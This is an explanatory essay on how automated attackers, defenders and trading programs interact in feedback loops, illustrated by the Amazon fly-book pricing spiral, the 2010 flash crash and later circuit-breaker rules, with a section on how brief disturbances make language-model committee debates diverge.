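# Collateral Damage When Automated Attackers and Defenders Reach Equilibrium at Machine Speed

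## Equilibrium, stability and bystanders

Programs now compete on stock exchanges, in email and across computer networks, often too fast for any person to step in. A trading program cancels its orders because another has started to sell, and a mail filter changes what it blocks because spammers have changed what they send. Much of the harm falls on people on neither side, such as a saver whose shares sell at a freak price or a job applicant whose letter goes to a junk folder. The best-known case is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues recount in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025).

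An automated attacker is a program that tries to take something, or get past something, without a person approving each step. An automated defender is a program that tries to stop it, also without a person approving each step. These labels fit markets loosely, because trading firms are rivals rather than attackers and defenders, but each firm's program still reacts to the other's. A bystander is a person or organisation that is neither attacker nor defender but is harmed by the contest. A false positive is a harmless message, user or action that a defence treats as hostile. An external cost is a harm that the party causing it does not bear and so tends to ignore. False positives are often external costs. For example, customers complain to a mail provider about spam that got through, but rarely about legitimate mail it blocked, because they don't know the mail was sent.

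### Existing and staying

A Nash equilibrium is a state in which neither side gains by changing only its own behaviour. It can still be a poor outcome for both. *Agentic Markets* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025), a survey of what happens when learning programs trade with one another, works through the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 3 each, two who defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets nothing. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so in equilibrium both defect and get 1, though both would get 3 if they cooperated.

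The existence of an equilibrium also doesn't mean that anyone will reach it or stay there. An equilibrium is stable if the system returns to it after a disturbance. A marble can rest at the bottom of a bowl or on top of an upturned one, but only the marble in the bowl will return after a nudge. Mathematicians call the set of starting points from which a system returns to an equilibrium that equilibrium's "basin of attraction". Bichler and colleagues prove that in the prisoner's dilemma, learners who improve their play in small enough steps end up defecting wherever they begin, so the basin includes every starting point. Other equilibria withstand only small disturbances. A market might absorb a thousand ordinary sales but collapse after one enormous one.

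### Two pricing programs on Amazon

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Fifteen used copies were on sale from $35.54, and the cheaper of two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes reloading the page until he worked out the pattern in the prices. Once a day, a seller named profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of a seller named bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

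Each rule makes some sense on its own. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than every other seller. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and was relying on its better customer ratings. If someone ordered, it would have to buy profnath's copy and resell it, so it needed a margin.

Nothing in the two rules limited the price. One full round multiplies it by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so the price rose by nearly 27% a day and doubled in under three days. On the day of discovery bordeebook's price was 1.270589 times $1,730,045.91, or roughly $2.198 million. Ten rounds at 1.268 bring that to $23.70 million, which closely matches the recorded peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) gives the same peak and the same multipliers, rounded. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed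 to $134.97, again 1.270589 times as much, so bordeebook's rule was apparently still running. If profnath's old rule had also resumed, the prices would have started climbing again.

If one seller sets its price at *a* times the other's, and the other sets its price at *b* times the first's, then after *n* rounds the price is the starting price times (*ab*)ⁿ. When *ab* is below 1, any disturbance shrinks each round and the prices settle, but when *ab* is above 1, the prices keep rising. Neither program calculated gains and losses, so "equilibrium" here means only a pair of prices that neither rule would change. For the fly book, the only such pair was zero and zero, and any positive price moved away from it.

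Adding a fixed sum to one of the rules gives a more ordinary resting point. Suppose seller A charges half of B's price plus $10, and B charges 1.2 times A's price. Prices of $25 and $30 satisfy both rules. The product of the responses is 0.6, so if a glitch pushes A's price to $35, the next rounds bring it to $31, then $28.60, then $27.16. Now let A charge half of B's price *minus* $10, and B charge 2.4 times A's price. An equilibrium still exists, at $50 and $120, but the product is 1.2. A one-dollar error grows by a fifth every round, and in practice nobody would ever see those prices. (Where the two sides respond in opposite directions the product is negative. Its size still decides the matter, and the system swings from side to side on the way.)

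The same arithmetic applies when the two numbers are how much effort an attacker adds for each unit of defence and how much a defender adds for each unit of attack. Real responses are rarely so constant, though, and budgets or physical limits stop most runaways well before they reach $23 million.

### What delay adds

Delay helped the two booksellers because each round of their loop took a day. From $134.97, the price would have needed 51 rounds to pass the peak, so somebody might have looked at the page during those seven weeks. At one round per millisecond, the same climb takes about a twentieth of a second. Whether a loop runs away depends on the product of the responses, but a person can intervene only if the rounds are slow enough.

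Delay does a different kind of harm in a loop that is meant to correct itself. Suppose a filter is set to hold a website's traffic at 1,000 requests a second. Each second it blocks 1.2 more requests for every request above the target, or lets 1.2 more through for every request below it. A surge then pushes traffic to 100 requests a second above the target. The table shows the gap between actual traffic and the target over time, first with up-to-date readings and then with readings one second old.

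| Second | Gap, current readings | Gap, readings one second old |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +100 | +100 |
| 1 | −20 | +100 |
| 2 | +4 | −20 |
| 3 | −1 | −140 |
| 4 | 0 | −116 |
| 5 | 0 | +52 |
| 6 | 0 | +191 |
| 7 | 0 | +129 |
| 8 | 0 | −101 |
| 9 | 0 | −255 |

When its readings are stale, the filter keeps correcting a problem that no longer exists. By the ninth second it is turning away 255 requests that the site had room for, presumably including some from ordinary visitors. With current readings, this loop settles as long as the filter corrects by less than 2 requests for each request of error. A one-second delay halves that limit to 1. Bichler and colleagues note a related trade-off for learning programs, in which too large a step can overshoot or oscillate and a very small one slows progress. A defender under attack will usually want the large step.

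### Learners that circle

The booksellers' rules were fixed, but most attackers and defenders adapt, and adaptation can keep a system moving for ever around an equilibrium it never reaches. The standard illustration is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. One wins a dollar if the coins match, and the other wins it if they differ. In a security version of the game, an attacker picks one of two doors to try and a defender picks one to guard. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal odds, because an opponent can exploit any lean towards one side.

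Suppose both sides learn by doing more of whatever has worked. If the defender guards the front door 60% of the time, the attacker drifts towards the back door. Once most attacks come at the back, the defender drifts there too, which makes the front attractive again, and the cycle repeats. In the idealised case where both sides adjust continuously, they follow a closed loop around the half-and-half equilibrium. Real programs adjust in steps, and each step moves them slightly further from equilibrium. With the step size that Bichler and colleagues use in their simulation, the distance grows by about half a per cent a step, so it doubles in roughly 140 steps. In *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras (2021) studied a common learning rule in which players see the results of actual random choices. They proved that the players drift away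 from the equilibrium and, in the limit, put everything on one option at a time.

Making one side faster does not fix this. In a matching-pennies test in *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates* (2019), a higher learning rate for one player stretched the motion along that player's axis but did not move the equilibrium. Memory seems to help more. *Global Behavior of Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Games with Memory Asymmetry* (2024) proves that when only one player can condition on past rounds, the other converges to a half-and-half mix of actions from any starting point.

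Learners can also cycle in games other than matching pennies. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley described a game with three options per player in which learners spiral away from the only equilibrium and settle into a six-step cycle. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, give a test for which cycles are stable, meaning that small disturbances leave the pattern of play unchanged. A contest can therefore be quite predictable without ever being at equilibrium. In one well-studied game, players can also get far better payoffs around the cycle than at the equilibrium.

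Hammond and colleagues (February 2025) also hold that cycles "need not carry any risk" in themselves, but they worry that cycles break guarantees designers were counting on. They cite auctions in which automated bidders can fail to settle on their true valuations, even though the rules make honest bidding the best policy. They are more concerned about chaos, meaning motion so sensitive to its starting point that prediction fails. They report that chaos can become the norm in mathematical models of learning as the number of learners grows. To the best of their knowledge, nobody had seen such dynamics in the frontier AI systems of the time.

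In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had committees of five language models debate policy questions for 20 rounds. They first removed all randomness, so that exact reruns gave identical transcripts, and then reworded the question without changing its meaning. The debates drifted apart and often ended in a different recommendation. In commercial systems, repeated runs drifted apart even when the wording stayed the same. On one of the twelve scenarios, the gap between runs widened by about 2% a round when all five members were the same model with no assigned roles, and by about 10% a round when the committee mixed models. As in the booksellers' loop, each round multiplied the gap by a little more than 1. Letting members see less of the earlier argument slowed the divergence. The researchers do not claim to have proved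 chaos in the strict sense, and they studied policy debates rather than conflicts between attackers and defenders.

Some evidence, however, suggests that interacting AI systems can settle. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) finds that debates among language models settle within the range of the models' own underlying beliefs, which at least limits how far the debates can drift. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) sets out conditions under which agents that reason about their opponents converge towards equilibrium in repeated games. Whether competing AI systems settle probably depends a good deal on the contest.

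### Collapse and steady loss

Bystanders can lose in two ways. The first is sudden collapse, when a loop with a product above 1, or a shock too big for the basin of attraction, pushes the system far from its previous state. Everyone notices, and someone eventually shuts something down. The second is a steady loss at a stable equilibrium, where nothing crashes or sets off an alarm and neither side has a reason to change.

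Bichler and colleagues analyse a contest whose equilibrium is both stable and wasteful. Two rivals spend money to win a prize worth 1, and each one's chance of winning is the square of its own spending divided by the sum of both squares. In equilibrium each spends one half, so together they spend the full value of the prize and each has an expected gain of zero. After a small disturbance, their spending returns to the same level. If the spending also blocked an innocent user's account, that harm would not affect either rival's payoff, so it would not change the equilibrium.

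Harm to bystanders has been measured in Germany's petrol markets, though the programs there belonged to rival sellers rather than attackers and defenders. Filling stations began widely adopting adaptive pricing programs in 2017. According to research that Hammond and colleagues summarise, adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two sellers and by 9% across all markets with any competition, most likely because the programs had learned not to undercut each other. Drivers paid more as a result. How dramatic a failure looks is a poor guide to the harm it does. The fly book reached an absurd price but hurt almost nobody, because used copies were still available for $35.54.

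AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps without a person directing each one. Writers on these agents have mostly focused on dramatic instability. Hammond and colleagues use the 2010 flash crash as their leading example of a feedback loop between autonomous programs. They stress its speed and, citing Matthijs Maas (2018), expect more such instability as fast-moving agents multiply. Vincent Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva, in a 2025 essay for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, also treat the crash as a precedent. They imagine two states whose attacking and defending cyber agents each learn that aggression works, until the exchange becomes a spiral of real attacks. Gideon Lichfield, in *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025), imagines a flash crash across "all networked systems in the world". He wrote the essay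 for Bloomberg, though it is sometimes credited to the security writer Bruce Schneier, who reposted it on his site.

These are arguments by analogy. Lichfield's cascade is openly fiction, set in July 2028, and the SIPRI duel is hypothetical. The analogy also depends on a particular reading of the 2010 crash. Hammond and colleagues themselves note that later studies found the fast trading programs contributed to it but did not cause it.

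## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The crash started in Chicago's futures market, spread to shares in New York within minutes and ended in little more than half an hour. Staff at the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), took almost five months to reconstruct it. Their final findings, published on 30 September 2010, are included in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues reproduce the staff's chronology in *The Flash Crash* (2017), their study of the traders in the futures contract where the crash began.

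### Thirteen minutes of selling

Investors were already nervous that day about Greek debt and the British election. Mary Schapiro, then chairman of the SEC, told Congress in her *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* that the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, had lost about 1.5% by 2:00 p.m. New York time.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Its price falls when shares fall, so a fund that owns shares can sell E-minis to protect itself. The company set the program to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time", as the regulators' staff put it. The sale produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position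 so far that year.

Selling in proportion to volume is usually cautious, because heavy trading usually means plenty of buyers, but volume was a misleading guide that afternoon. The early buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. They could take only so many contracts before they began to sell, often to one another. These resales brought in no one who meant to keep the contracts, but they raised the volume, which made the fund company's program sell faster.

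The booksellers' arithmetic shows how selling in such a loop can keep growing. If each contract the program sells leads to eleven trades over the next minute, counting the sale itself, the program then sells another 0.99 contracts (11 × 0.09), and the loop slowly dies down. With twelve trades, it sells another 1.08, and the selling grows. The example only illustrates how a 9% rate can become dangerous when contracts change hands quickly, as the regulators' staff did not measure the loop this way.

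Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, spread the selling pressure to New York. They bought E-minis cheaply in Chicago and sold the matching shares, or funds that track the S&P 500.

By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, or roughly 2,700 a minute. At 2:45:28 the orders waiting to buy E-minis totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the depth at the start of the day. At its average pace, the program alone could have filled them all in under half a minute.

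### The five-second pause

At that moment a circuit breaker in the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. A circuit breaker is a rule, fixed in advance, that pauses or slows a whole system when a measured quantity crosses a threshold.

The exchange had designed this trading pause to prevent cascades of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a given level. One such sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. The exchange's system, Stop Logic, checks whether the waiting stop orders would move the price outside a fixed range, which for the E-mini was 6 index points, or about half a per cent. If they would, trading pauses. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place until an auction, like the one that opens each day's trading, sets a new price.

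Trading resumed at 2:45:33. Prices steadied, then rose, and by 3:08 p.m. the E-mini was back near its level before the drop.

CME Group, which owns the exchange, credits the pause with bringing buyers back and so with the recovery of the whole market. The timing supports this, since prices had been falling for minutes and turned within seconds. But low prices attract buyers anyway, and one episode is not enough to separate the two effects. It does seem clear that the change came from buyers, because the seller had not let up. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the program finished at around 2:51 p.m. It therefore sold its last 40,000 contracts in about six minutes, more than twice as fast as before, while the price was climbing.

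### How shares came to trade at a cent

The pause applied only to futures. The Dow kept falling until 2:47 p.m., when it was 9.16% below the previous day's close. More than half of that drop happened in five minutes. The stock market also had market-wide circuit breakers, but they required a fall of at least 10%.

To protect themselves, trading firms had programmed many of their systems to pull back, or leave the market entirely, if a broad index moved abnormally, as Schapiro explained in a September 2010 speech, *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure*. Such a limit is a kill switch, a control that stops one participant or one system, by hand or automatically. It is sensible for a single firm, because a sudden fall might mean terrible news or faulty data, and a program that keeps buying in either case can lose a great deal before anyone checks it. But a movement in the index made firms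 withdraw from thousands of individual stocks, including those of companies about which there was no news.

The Chicago pause had stopped buyers and sellers together and let orders accumulate. The firms' kill switches removed professional buyers one firm at a time, while everyone else's sell orders kept arriving.

Some of those orders traded at placeholder prices. Some market makers, firms that offer both to buy and to sell a share, had a duty to quote a price on each side. If they did not want to trade, they could meet this duty with a "stub quote", such as an offer to buy at a cent, which nobody expected an order to reach. However, many investors use market orders, which trade at the best price available, whatever that is. Once the genuine offers had gone, that price was a cent for some sellers and $100,000 for some buyers. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at a cent at 2:47:54,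 according to CME Group, more than two minutes after the futures had turned upwards. Schapiro told Congress that a human trader would probably have prevented such trades, whereas automated systems "follow their coded logic regardless of outcome".

Once most firms had left the market, staying became a worse choice for the rest. A lone buyer would have had to absorb everyone's selling without knowing whether the prices were real. Mass withdrawal was therefore an equilibrium, but it lasted only minutes because futures prices recovered and gave firms a reason to return. The losses of investors whose orders traded at a cent were an external cost of the firms' withdrawal.

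The exchanges' defences may also have interacted badly. When a stock fell far enough, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in it so that a human market maker could find buyers. Orders then went to other exchanges, which did not slow down. Procter & Gamble reached its low, a fall of about 37%, on another venue after New York had slowed trading in it. CME Group regards this as a failure of coordination, but the SEC and CFTC staff also recorded the opposite view that the slowdown brought in buyers who absorbed some of the selling.

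Two exchanges had also stopped sending orders to a third, NYSE Arca, shortly before the steep fall. The rules allowed this if another exchange repeatedly took more than a second to respond, but NYSE Arca denied having problems that justified this. Private trading venues normally handled about 30% of share volume but only 10% at the height of the disruption, so the public exchanges received most of the selling when they had the fewest buyers.

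### Who was left with losses

About 86% of securities stayed within 10% of their 2:40 p.m. price, according to the preliminary report. The rest fell further, and over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities were at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 level. About 70% of the securities with these extreme trades were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of investments but trade like a single share.

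After the market closed, officials from the exchanges agreed to cancel any trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at a price 60% or more away from the last price at or before 2:40. For a share last priced at $40, they would cancel sales at $16 or less but let a sale at $17 stand, even if the share closed at $40.

The rule therefore covered the penny trades but not the less extreme losses. Many of these fell on people who had placed stop-loss orders for protection. Schapiro estimated that more than $2 billion of individual investors' stop-loss orders were triggered between 2:30 and 3:00 p.m. If each had sold at 10% below the day's closing price, she calculated, the investors would have lost more than $200 million. She meant this as an illustration, and nobody seems to have published a count of the actual losses.

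Some investors also had to pay tax. In an interview with Schapiro a year later, a presenter on the radio programme Marketplace described listeners whose stop-loss orders had left them with "huge tax bills". Selling a share that has gained value over many years makes the gain taxable, even if the sale was accidental and the owner buys the share back the next day.

In the preliminary analysis, short sales, in which a trader sells borrowed shares, made up about 70% of the trades against stub quotes between 2:45 and 2:50 p.m. and about 90% in the next five minutes, so not everyone who sold at a cent was a small saver. Cancellation could also leave a trader owing shares he no longer had, if he bought at a cent, resold at $40 and then had only the purchase cancelled. The exchanges set the 60% threshold for cancelling trades only after the crash, so nobody trading at 2:46 could know which trades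 would stand, which gave traders another reason to stay out of the market. CME Group asked regulators for a standard set in advance.

The SEC banned stub quotes. From 6 December 2010, market makers had to keep their quotes within set percentages of the best national prices, as WatersTechnology's *SEC Bans Stub Quotes* reported. Exchanges also introduced pauses for individual stocks, which the Limit Up-Limit Down price bands later replaced.

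### The dispute over the cause

The regulators' staff gave the sell program the leading role in the crash. CME Group objected the next day, pointing out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and that the program made less than 5% of all sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. More than half of the program's selling came while prices were rising. CME Group put more weight on bad news from Europe and the market's mood before the order arrived.

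The 5% figure weakens the staff's account less than it seems to. The program took 9% of the *previous* minute's volume, so if volume doubled from one minute to the next, its share of current trading would drop to 4.5%. Total volume is also a poor basis for judging the order's size when traders rapidly buy and resell the same contracts. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the firms whose business was buying and reselling E-minis within the day never held a combined net position of more than 6,000 contracts over the four days studied. The program's order was for 75,000 contracts, more than 12 times that amount.

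CME Group is right, however, that the program cannot explain the crash by itself, since prices rose while it was selling fastest. Worry about bad news from Europe can explain falling prices, but it hardly explains why the Dow lost 573 points in five minutes and regained 543 of them in about ninety seconds.

Researchers have also disagreed about how forcefully the program sold. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who studied the program's trades, found that half its orders were market orders, which are designed to trade immediately. They also suggested that the usual link between E-minis and the matching fund in New York may have broken down, which would have cut the Chicago market off from buyers elsewhere.

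Kirilenko and colleagues examined whether high-frequency traders behaved differently during the crash. They classified accounts by how they had traded on the three preceding days, then compared how each group's holdings moved with the price, second by second. High-frequency traders tended to buy when the price was rising and sell when it was falling, and they did the same during the crash. A slower group of intermediaries normally bought when prices fell and sold when they rose, but this pattern changed during the crash.

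The fast traders apparently did not start the crash by suddenly changing how they traded. But in the study's original version, the researchers judged that these traders seemed to have worsened the fall by competing with other sellers for the few remaining buyers, and they described the rapid resales as a "hot potato" effect. Both findings can be true because a program that sells into a falling price does little damage when there are many buyers and much more when there are few.

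The staff report and the Kirilenko study support each other less than they might seem to, because they are not independent. The staff based part of their account on the study's original version, and all four of its authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. The study also covers only the E-mini, so it doesn't explain why Accenture traded at a cent.

### Navinder Sarao

Nearly five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house near Heathrow Airport. He is the closest thing to an attacker in this case. He used spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. The National reports that he used a program he had designed to place enormous sell orders and quickly withdraw them. Other traders' programs use the list of waiting orders to predict the price, so a large false sell order can push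 the price down. The spoofer can then buy at the lower price.

Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, according to Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016). He agreed to forfeit $12.9 million. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home detention, on top of the four months he had already spent in a London jail. Prosecutors had asked her to spare him more prison time because he had helped catch other market manipulators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending* reports that the government used what he taught investigators to reprogram its detection software, and then charged more than a dozen other people.

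Spoofing could help explain why, according to the preliminary report, sell orders for E-minis far outnumbered buy orders between 2:30 and 2:45 p.m. False sell orders would have made the market look weaker than it was and might have frightened buyers away. But Sarao's guilty plea does not establish how much of the fall he caused, and he used his program over five years, nearly all of which passed without a crash.

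The other explanations have the same problem. The fund company and others had carried out hedges of similar size before, and high-frequency traders had followed the same pattern on the three previous days. 6 May differed because these things came together in a market already short of buyers. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010), his statement on the final report, that "there was no one culprit".

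Kirilenko and colleagues interpret the events using a model of such crashes that Jennifer Huang and Jiang Wang published in 2008. In the model, staying ready to buy at all times is costly, so market makers choose to carry too little risk to absorb a rare flood of selling. When one comes, the price must fall far before anyone will buy. On this account, a large enough sale can push prices out of the market's basin of attraction even without bad news, a faulty program or a crime.

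## Trading halts and speed limits after 2010

The market-wide circuit breakers, which did not trigger during the flash crash, were a response to the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow fell 22.6%. A year later US exchanges agreed to stop all trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day, and for two hours if it fell 400. They have had trouble choosing the thresholds ever since. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which a panel of exchanges and trading firms wrote at the SEC's request, traces the changes. The breaker first halted trading on 27 October 1997, when the Dow was down only 4.54%. The Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. The exchanges then raised the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30%. Those were too high to be triggered in 2010, and the exchanges lowered them in 2012.

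The current rule compares the S&P 500 with its closing value the day before. If the index falls 7%, every US exchange stops trading shares and share options for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops trading for another 15 minutes. Each of these halts can happen only once a day and only before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the rest of the day.

### Limit Up-Limit Down

Limit Up-Limit Down keeps each share's price within a moving band and pauses trading in that share if the price stays at the edge. Exchanges must prevent trades outside the band, which is based on the average price of trades over the previous five minutes, called the reference price. For large companies and the busier exchange-traded funds, the band extends 5% either side of the reference price. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the example of a large company's share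 with a reference price of $25, whose band runs from $23.75 to $26.25. Most other shares have a 10% band, and shares priced at $3 or less have wider ones.

Suppose a wave of selling pushes the cheapest offer down to $23.75. This starts a 15-second "limit state", during which buyers can still trade at $23.75. If they take everything on offer at that price, or the sellers cancel, ordinary trading continues. Otherwise the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause, which applies on every exchange.

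Trading resumes with an auction, which collects orders to find a single price that balances buyers and sellers. NYSE's *Amendment 12 Overview* sets out the price limits for exchanges that run these auctions electronically. In this example, the price can go no lower than $22.56, which is 5% below the old lower limit, and no higher than the old upper limit of $26.25. If there are still too many sellers, the pause lasts another five minutes and the floor drops to $21.38. This repeats, with the next floor at $20.19, until the auction succeeds. Other exchanges have to wait for the listing exchange to reopen the share.

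In 2025 securities entered a limit state 97,195 times. Only 10,763 pauses followed, or about 43 a day, so most limit states ended within 15 seconds. Shares priced at $3 or more outside the large-company group made up 41% of securities but accounted for about 65% of the pauses.

Because the band follows the price, a share can lose much of its value without a pause in trading. If it falls steadily by 4% every five minutes, the five-minute average stays only about 2% above the current price. The share can lose nearly 40% in an hour without reaching the edge of its band. The rule gives buyers time to respond to a sudden drop but does not pause trading during a sustained decline like this one.

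It also covers only the regular trading day, from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. Several US exchanges are preparing to trade overnight, and the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) allows fixed price bands, usually 20%, between 9:00 p.m. and 4:00 a.m. The exchanges expect to start using them on 6 December 2026. Trading will not pause automatically when a share reaches the edge of its band overnight, but the share's listing exchange can choose to halt trading until the night session ends.

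### 24 August 2015

Limit Up-Limit Down faced its first severe test on a Monday morning, when S&P 500 futures had fallen 5% before the stock market opened. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces the summary from a research note that SEC staff later wrote about the day. In the first minutes, most exchange-traded products traded at more than five times their usual volume. Orders waiting near the current price were more than 90% below normal, so heavy selling met very few buyers.

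Exchanges paused trading 1,278 times on August 24, 2015. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016), 327 exchange-traded products accounted for 1,058 of these pauses, an average of more than three each. Nearly a fifth of all exchange-traded funds lost 20% or more, and some fell much further than the shares they held.

Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its contents. If a fund holding $50 worth of shares trades at $45, they buy the fund and sell the shares. That morning they often could not do both. The New York Stock Exchange opens some shares partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 a.m. it had opened only 38% of the S&P 500 companies it listed. Trading pauses in the funds also kept arbitrageurs from buying them. Late openings cannot fully explain the gap, because a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 also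 fell much further than the shares it held, all of which had opened on time.

NYSE Arca, an exchange that lists many exchange-traded funds, allowed only a small price change each time a fund reopened after a halt. SEC staff found that this limit slowed the recovery and may have caused further halts, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*. For example, if a fund worth $50 has dropped to $35 and may reopen no more than 5% higher, it resumes at $36.75 at most. As buyers push the price towards $50, it reaches the top of its new band and trading stops again.

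Meanwhile the market-wide breaker was relying on old prices. The S&P 500 index generally uses each share's last price on its listing exchange, so it still had Friday's closing prices for shares that had not yet opened in New York. The index never fell by more than 5.2%, but at the prices people were paying on other exchanges, the same shares had fallen by about 8%, past the breaker's 7% threshold. New York's slow openings, themselves a precaution, had kept the breaker from halting trading, though nobody knows whether a halt would have helped.

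Prices had mostly recovered by midday, too late for investors who had already sold. The financial adviser Theodore Feight told InvestmentNews that his clients lost $5.5 million within three minutes of the opening. He had placed stop-loss orders to sell after a 15% fall, but some were executed only after a fall of about 30%.

The exchanges' main response was to change how trading restarts. Under the old rule, other exchanges could resume after ten minutes even if the listing exchange had not found a price. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (Federal Register, 2017) approved the present rule, which makes them wait for that price. The floor that drops every five minutes came in at the same time.

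### China, January 2016

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016 and suspended it after four trading days. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended trading for the day, according to *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016) from BOFIT, a research institute of the Bank of Finland.

On Monday 4 January the index fell 5%. Sell orders piled up at brokerages as investors tried to get out before a full-day closure could trap them. When trading resumed, the index hit the 7% limit in only seven minutes, on the heaviest volume of the day, according to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016). On Thursday the breaker closed the market again after 29 minutes, according to Cendrowski's *China's Trading Day Only Lasted 29 Minutes* (2016). The 15-minute halt took up about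 half of that time. The securities regulator suspended the breaker that evening and said it had amplified volatility. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, by Wang, Kim and colleagues, also concludes that the breaker failed to stabilise the market.

US exchanges had been through something similar in October 1997, with thresholds almost the same as China's 5% and 7%. Trading first halted when the Dow had fallen 4.54%. After trading resumed, the Dow fell to the second threshold, at about 7%, in only 24 minutes. Because it was late in the afternoon, the second halt closed the market for the day. The MWCB Working Group recounts that many people afterwards thought the low thresholds, set close together and with a closure at the second, might have added to the selling.

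### The magnet effect

Economists call this the magnet effect, the tendency of an approaching halt to speed up the selling it was meant to stop. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam worked out the theory in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994). Someone selling a large holding would usually spread the sales over time, because selling everything at once pushes the price down. But a halt might block the later sales, so as the market nears the threshold, it becomes worth accepting a worse price to sell now. Each such sale moves the market closer to the threshold and can prompt more selling, much as the booksellers' price rises prompted further rises.

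Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, reach a similar result with a different model. In their model, optimistic investors borrow to buy shares, which is manageable as long as they can sell quickly if prices fall. They cannot sell during a halt, so they reduce their holdings beforehand, which leaves the more pessimistic investors to set the price. As the price nears the threshold for a halt, volatility rises sharply and the price becomes more likely to reach the threshold than it would be without the breaker. An earlier draft by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) also finds that the breaker tends to lower the share price.

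The strength of the effect presumably depends on how much a halt harms the people caught in it. Most investors can tolerate a 15-minute wait, but a fund that owes its customers cash today has a much bigger problem if it cannot sell until tomorrow. China set its full-day closure only two percentage points beyond its short halt, compared with 13 under the present US rule.

### March 2020

The US thresholds of 2012 were first triggered during the Covid-19 pandemic, when 7% falls halted the market four times in eight trading days. The table gives the MWCB Working Group's figures, with each fall measured from the previous day's close.

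| Date in 2020 | Time of halt | Largest fall that day | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 8.01% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.58% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12.18% | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 9.83% | 5.2% |

The halt mechanism worked. Exchanges promptly stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Chicago's futures market was slower because its staff listened for the announcement on a conference call and then stopped trading by hand. That took about a minute, during which about 4,400 contracts traded.

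It is harder to tell whether the halts calmed the market. The working group thinks they did, because prices were less volatile after trading resumed. But in its detailed analysis, volatility mostly fell back to the level of that turbulent spring, while its conclusions compare the result to January, when the market was calm. The group also had no comparison day on which the index fell 7% and trading continued. Its members were exchanges and trading firms, which had designed the rules or worked under them for years.

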